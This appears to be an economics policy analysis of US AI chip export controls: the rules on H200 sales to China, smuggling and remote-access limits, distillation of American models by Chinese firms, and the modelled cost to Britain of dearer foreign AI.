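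The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing of chip exports to most of the world. It exempted 18 allies, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Most other countries would each have had a fixed allowance of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips up to 2027. The rule also required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models.

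BIS abandoned the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. But it did not formally repeal the text, so companies couldn't be sure which parts still applied. In guidance issued a year later, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences for the sales it covered, but let law-abiding data centres keep using the chips they already had. BIS did not issue a formal repeal until 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new rule removes most of the framework, including the control on model weights.

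Bellon and colleagues wrongly treated the framework as in force in their IMF paper on Britain, which they finished in June 2026. They wrote that Britain can buy advanced chips freely because it is in the framework's top tier. Britain can buy them freely, but only because the licence requirements in the remaining rules apply to other countries.

### What China may buy

The most advanced American chips remain off limits to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export the H200 and weaker chips there. By BIS's measure, the H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20.

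To export the chips to China, a seller must certify that the United States has enough of them and that the export won't delay American customers' orders, according to *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China*. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post on a data-centre contractor's blog, adds that sales to China can't exceed 50% of the volume sold in the United States.

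The laboratory test also lets the government collect money. Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing, where they incur a 25% tariff, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips as imports. For the H200, the United States has thus replaced a near-ban with a surcharge and a quota.

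This limit may not have been the binding one. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200, days after President Trump announced the sales. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. If it turns H200s away, China's own rule is keeping Chinese AI short of chips, and a looser American policy would not increase the supply.

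### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese model that anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using benchmark scores. An Epoch AI estimate published in October put open-weight models from all countries six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Both estimates leave out models that laboratories have built but not released.

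Test scores can also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Bellon and colleagues report that open-weight models come within 2% of the leading models on routine tests, but that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, scores only about 74% as high on an index with harder reasoning tasks. That comparison predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may now be smaller.

The gap in computing power is much wider. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI clusters it could identify, and China 15%. Its data covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese companies have good reason to hide what they own. Bellon and colleagues note that China also stopped reporting to the main public ranking of supercomputers around 2023. The true ratio could therefore be much smaller or larger than five to one.

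Chinese factories are not close to filling the gap. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire (2025) expected Huawei's 2026 output to provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* estimates that the January rule would let China buy about 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, twice what all Chinese chipmakers could produce in 2026. Introl makes its money installing such hardware, so its figure deserves some caution, but it is reasonably consistent with the other two.

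The gap in model quality is small despite the large gap in computing power, partly because the computing power used for training has grown so quickly. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the amount used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. At that pace, a country with a fifth of the computing power could repeat a given training run about a year later, or sooner if better methods had reduced the computing power needed. National totals also matter less for a single model than for a whole economy, because a government or a large company can concentrate its chips in one place. Chinese developers have also had help from smuggled and rented chips and from American models.

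### Serving users

Companies need chips to run a model as well as to train it. Running one for hundreds of millions of people takes a great many chips, and a shortage is harder to hide there than in training. DeepSeek stopped letting customers top up their accounts for its paid service in February 2025 because it was short of servers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said the year before that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research.

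The people who made these remarks wanted more chips, and American companies have rationed their services too. Still, Lin's comparison suggests a real difference. A laboratory that uses most of its chips to serve current customers has few left to develop its next model.

The task model gives a rough idea of how a shortage of AI work affects output. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in AI's 80% of tasks raised output to 3.6 times its old level. A second country with a fifth as much AI work would get a twofold increase in those tasks, and its output would reach only 1.7 times the old level. But if the first country later manages a hundredfold increase and the second a twentyfold one, their outputs are 4.8 and 4.2 times the old level. The shortage reduces output most in the early stages, before the tasks left to people become the main limit. Chip controls would therefore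 reduce a country's output less if its own laws reserved a lot of work for people, because extra chips would add less.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is around a million chips, or more than two years of Chinese production by Introl's estimate. But OpenAI alone was using about 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, so even leakage on this scale would not have given all of China's companies together as much capacity as one American laboratory.

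Prosecutors have caught only a small part of the smuggling. In December 2025 they unsealed a case involving $160 million of Nvidia chips, on the same day President Trump announced the H200 sales, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. At $30,000 a chip, that is a little over 5,000 chips, or about half a percent of a million.

American officials suspect that some chips reached China through Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in South-East Asia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). The case has added to a debate in Washington over whether the government does enough to stop such leaks (PBS News, *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December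 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to a separate PBS account of the hearing. *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (ABC News, 2026) gives the background. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Huang.

Renting chips is easier than smuggling them because the chips don't have to enter China. A Chinese company could use a data centre in Malaysia over the internet, and the controls on physical shipments didn't clearly apply. The US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the US government acted first by issuing a rule.

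According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule still controls the chips, and requires a licence if the seller knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also applies if the data centre takes on such a customer later. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days to continue. AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule less exactly, as treating remote access as an export.

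"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 using 2.8 million hours of chip time, on chips with about the same score. A company renting just under the limit would need five months to repeat that, and far longer to train one of today's leading models. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a customer can't get round the limit just by using several linked sites.

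The rule had an immediate effect, with SemiAnalysis tracking $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after it came out. This is good evidence that the old gap mattered, because the rule would not have disrupted business if no one had been using the gap. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese laboratories to train more at home and to serve users from abroad instead.

Enforcement depends on knowing who the customer is. Nvidia has said that it will make the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips use a tool to verify the identity and location of the chips' users, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). A Chinese laboratory could still rent chips through a shell company in another country. But a customer that needs thousands of chips for months is much easier to notice than a programmer who uses a foreign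 internet address, as some Italians did when their country lost access to ChatGPT.

### Learning from American models

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the work of discovering how to get good answers, and it takes few chips.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. It is standard, and American laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models to build competing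 ones.

How much distillation has helped Chinese developers narrow the gap is in dispute. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, since the official's account suggests that the chip controls would have worked if Chinese companies had played fair, and people close to those companies would like the companies' own research to get credit.

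The amounts of text involved are small. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fake accounts. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they came to about 16 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the text that Alibaba used to train Qwen3. So distillation can't have replaced ordinary training, which still takes many chips. But it could matter a lot in the last stage of training, when developers teach a model to reason and use tools.

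The larger gap in cybersecurity is consistent with distillation being important, because American companies restrict what their models will say about hacking, which leaves less to copy. But this is weak evidence, because Raschka and Epoch AI used different methods and Epoch's estimate is two months older. A better test would be whether Chinese progress slows after American companies get better at blocking fake accounts.

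Distillation is also limited because a developer that mainly copies needs another developer to stay ahead. It also doesn't relieve the shortage of chips for serving users. If China's models are good mostly because of distillation, export controls could still be holding back its economy even though they have had little effect on its models' test scores.

### What dearer foreign AI would cost Britain

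Countries that the controls don't target could also lose access through a future export rule, a supplier's market power or a breakdown in chip supply. Bellon and colleagues modelled such a loss for Britain, which depends heavily on American AI. They stress that the problem is speculative and that British firms currently buy foreign AI on competitive terms.

In the scenario, a 25% markup on the cost to British firms of adopting foreign AI cuts the year 5 gain in total factor productivity from 0.53% to 0.08%, and the output gain from 3.26% to 0.54%. The lost output is worth about £82 billion a year, more than twice what the modelled regulatory reform would add. A domestic alternative, assumed to be 90% as effective and free of the markup, recovers about half of the loss.

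It seems odd that a price rise of a quarter would wipe out 85% of the TFP gain. The explanation is how slowly costs fall in the model. The cost of adopting AI drops in a straight line to 20% of its starting level over 17 years, or by 4.7 points a year. By year 5 it has reached 76% of the starting level. Adding a quarter brings it back to 96%, about where it was at the end of year 1. The markup thus cancels four years of progress. The second and third columns below apply the same arithmetic to all the markups in the study:

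| Markup on foreign AI | Adoption cost in year 5 (start = 100) | When costs would be this high without a markup | TFP gain in year 5 | TFP gain with a domestic alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76 | Year 5 | 0.53% | |
| 15% | 88 | Middle of year 3 | 0.24% | 0.30% |
| 25% | 96 | End of year 1 | 0.08% | 0.30% |
| 40% | 107 | Never | None | 0.30% |

With a 40% markup, AI costs more in year 5 than it did at the start, so hardly any firm adopts it. (An annex to the paper gives the baseline gain as 1.53%, but this must be a misprint, since every other figure fits 0.53%.)

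In Bellon and colleagues' model, costs are falling by about 6% a year around year 5, but they cite evidence that the price of using an AI model of given quality has been falling by about 90% a year. If the whole cost of adoption fell that fast, a 25% markup would set British firms back by only five weeks, the time it would take for the price to fall by a fifth and cancel the markup. The delay would be about four months if costs halved each year, and exactly one year if they fell by 20% a year.

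The delay is probably between five weeks and four years. Firms also have to pay specialists and connect AI to their own systems, and those costs fall much more slowly than the price of an AI model. But a foreign supplier's markup wouldn't apply to them. If the supplier's fees made up a third of the cost of adoption, a 25% markup on them would raise the total by about 8%. Even if costs fell as slowly as the economic model assumes, the delay would then be 16 months instead of four years.

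Bellon and colleagues justify markups of 15% to 25% partly by citing the share of revenue that the US government takes from some chip exports. Those charges apply to chips bound for certain countries, such as China, and chips are only part of what a British firm pays for. The £82 billion is therefore best read as what a severe disruption would cost Britain if AI got cheaper slowly, not as the cost of existing American rules, which is close to nothing.

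A domestic alternative may also be easier to get than the scenario implies. British firms can download an open-weight model, and no foreign government can take it back. If the best one is three months behind the leading model, and the TFP gain from AI grows by about 0.17 points a year, as it does in the second half of the baseline, using it instead would reduce that gain by about 0.04 points. If the model is Chinese, a firm may have other reasons to avoid it, such as security. Running a downloaded model still takes chips, so a limit on buying chips would be harder for countries like Britain to get round than a limit on using American models.

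### Countries where the chips might leak

The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach China. Buyers with a US-headquartered parent company are exempt if the seller reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence.

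This probably harms those countries' data-centre industries more than their use of AI. A bank in Jakarta can use a model that runs in Japan or the United States, and the American restriction on renting applies to companies from China and other embargoed countries, not to Indonesian ones. The lost investment also matters less for local growth than its size suggests, because much of the price of a data centre goes on imported chips and servers. Local AI developers and companies that must keep their data inside the country are more likely to suffer.

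Frequent changes to export controls may do as much damage as the controls themselves. A data centre takes years to build and pay off, and American policy has changed direction several times since January 2025. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the latest rule, which is unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." An investor in Johor or São Paulo can't easily predict what the next rule will contain or which part of the government will write it.

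### Security and lost sales

The official reason for the controls is national security. The US government wants to keep American computing power from helping China's armed forces, and to stay ahead in a technology it expects to matter for military strength. Economic growth is a secondary consideration, and some supporters may even welcome a slower Chinese economy.

The controls mainly limit the number of chips China can get, which weakens the security case for them in one respect. Designing a weapon or breaking into a network might take a few hundred or a few thousand chips, which smugglers can supply, while putting an AI agent in every Chinese office would take millions. If a government gives its armed forces priority for scarce chips, the shortage falls mostly on civilian businesses. This argument is less persuasive for the most powerful models, which may matter most in a conflict, because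 training them takes very large clusters that are hard to assemble in secret.

Nvidia made about $17 billion in sales to China in the year to January 2025, or 13% of its revenue. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. In an article for investors, *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) puts the opportunity for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers at $70 billion. Even $70 billion is less than 0.25% of US GDP.

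The loss is smaller than that while chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers can make, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to another buyer at a similar price, and the world's total computing power stays the same. The January rule accounts for this possibility by requiring sellers to promise that exports won't delay American orders. Under these conditions, controls move AI growth from one country to another more than they reduce it.

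Export controls look worse for American firms in the long run. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani and colleagues, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers lost a total of $130 billion in stock-market value and tended to drop other Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover. The study found no sign that they replaced these customers with others at home or in friendly countries. Nvidia's rapid growth since then shows that a supplier with enough demand elsewhere can make up for lost Chinese sales, but demand for AI chips may not always exceed supply.

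Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the H200 sales on the ground that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", BIS reported in January. The idea is that Chinese programmers who write for Nvidia's chips will keep needing them, whereas a ban gives Huawei a captive market to learn from. This argument is weaker for now because Huawei can already sell everything it makes, so an H200 sold in China mostly adds to the country's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip. The argument gets stronger as Chinese factories catch up. Those factories depend on foreign chipmaking machines, which the United States and its allies also restrict, and these restrictions may affect how long the shortage of Chinese chips lasts more than the chip rules do.

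The European study by Misch and colleagues implies that AI adds about 0.2% to TFP a year. At that rate, if the shortage delayed China's use of AI by a year, its output would be roughly 0.2% lower than otherwise, or around $40 billion a year. China's lower wages would reduce this loss, but AI has improved a great deal since the experiments behind the estimate, which would increase it, perhaps several times over.

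A delay like this improves security only if the leader uses the time well. If open-weight models are six months behind at hacking, American software companies have six months to find and fix the flaws that a leading model can already exploit, before anyone can download a model that exploits them too. A company gains nothing from the lead if it spends those months waiting for its own lawyers to approve the leading model.
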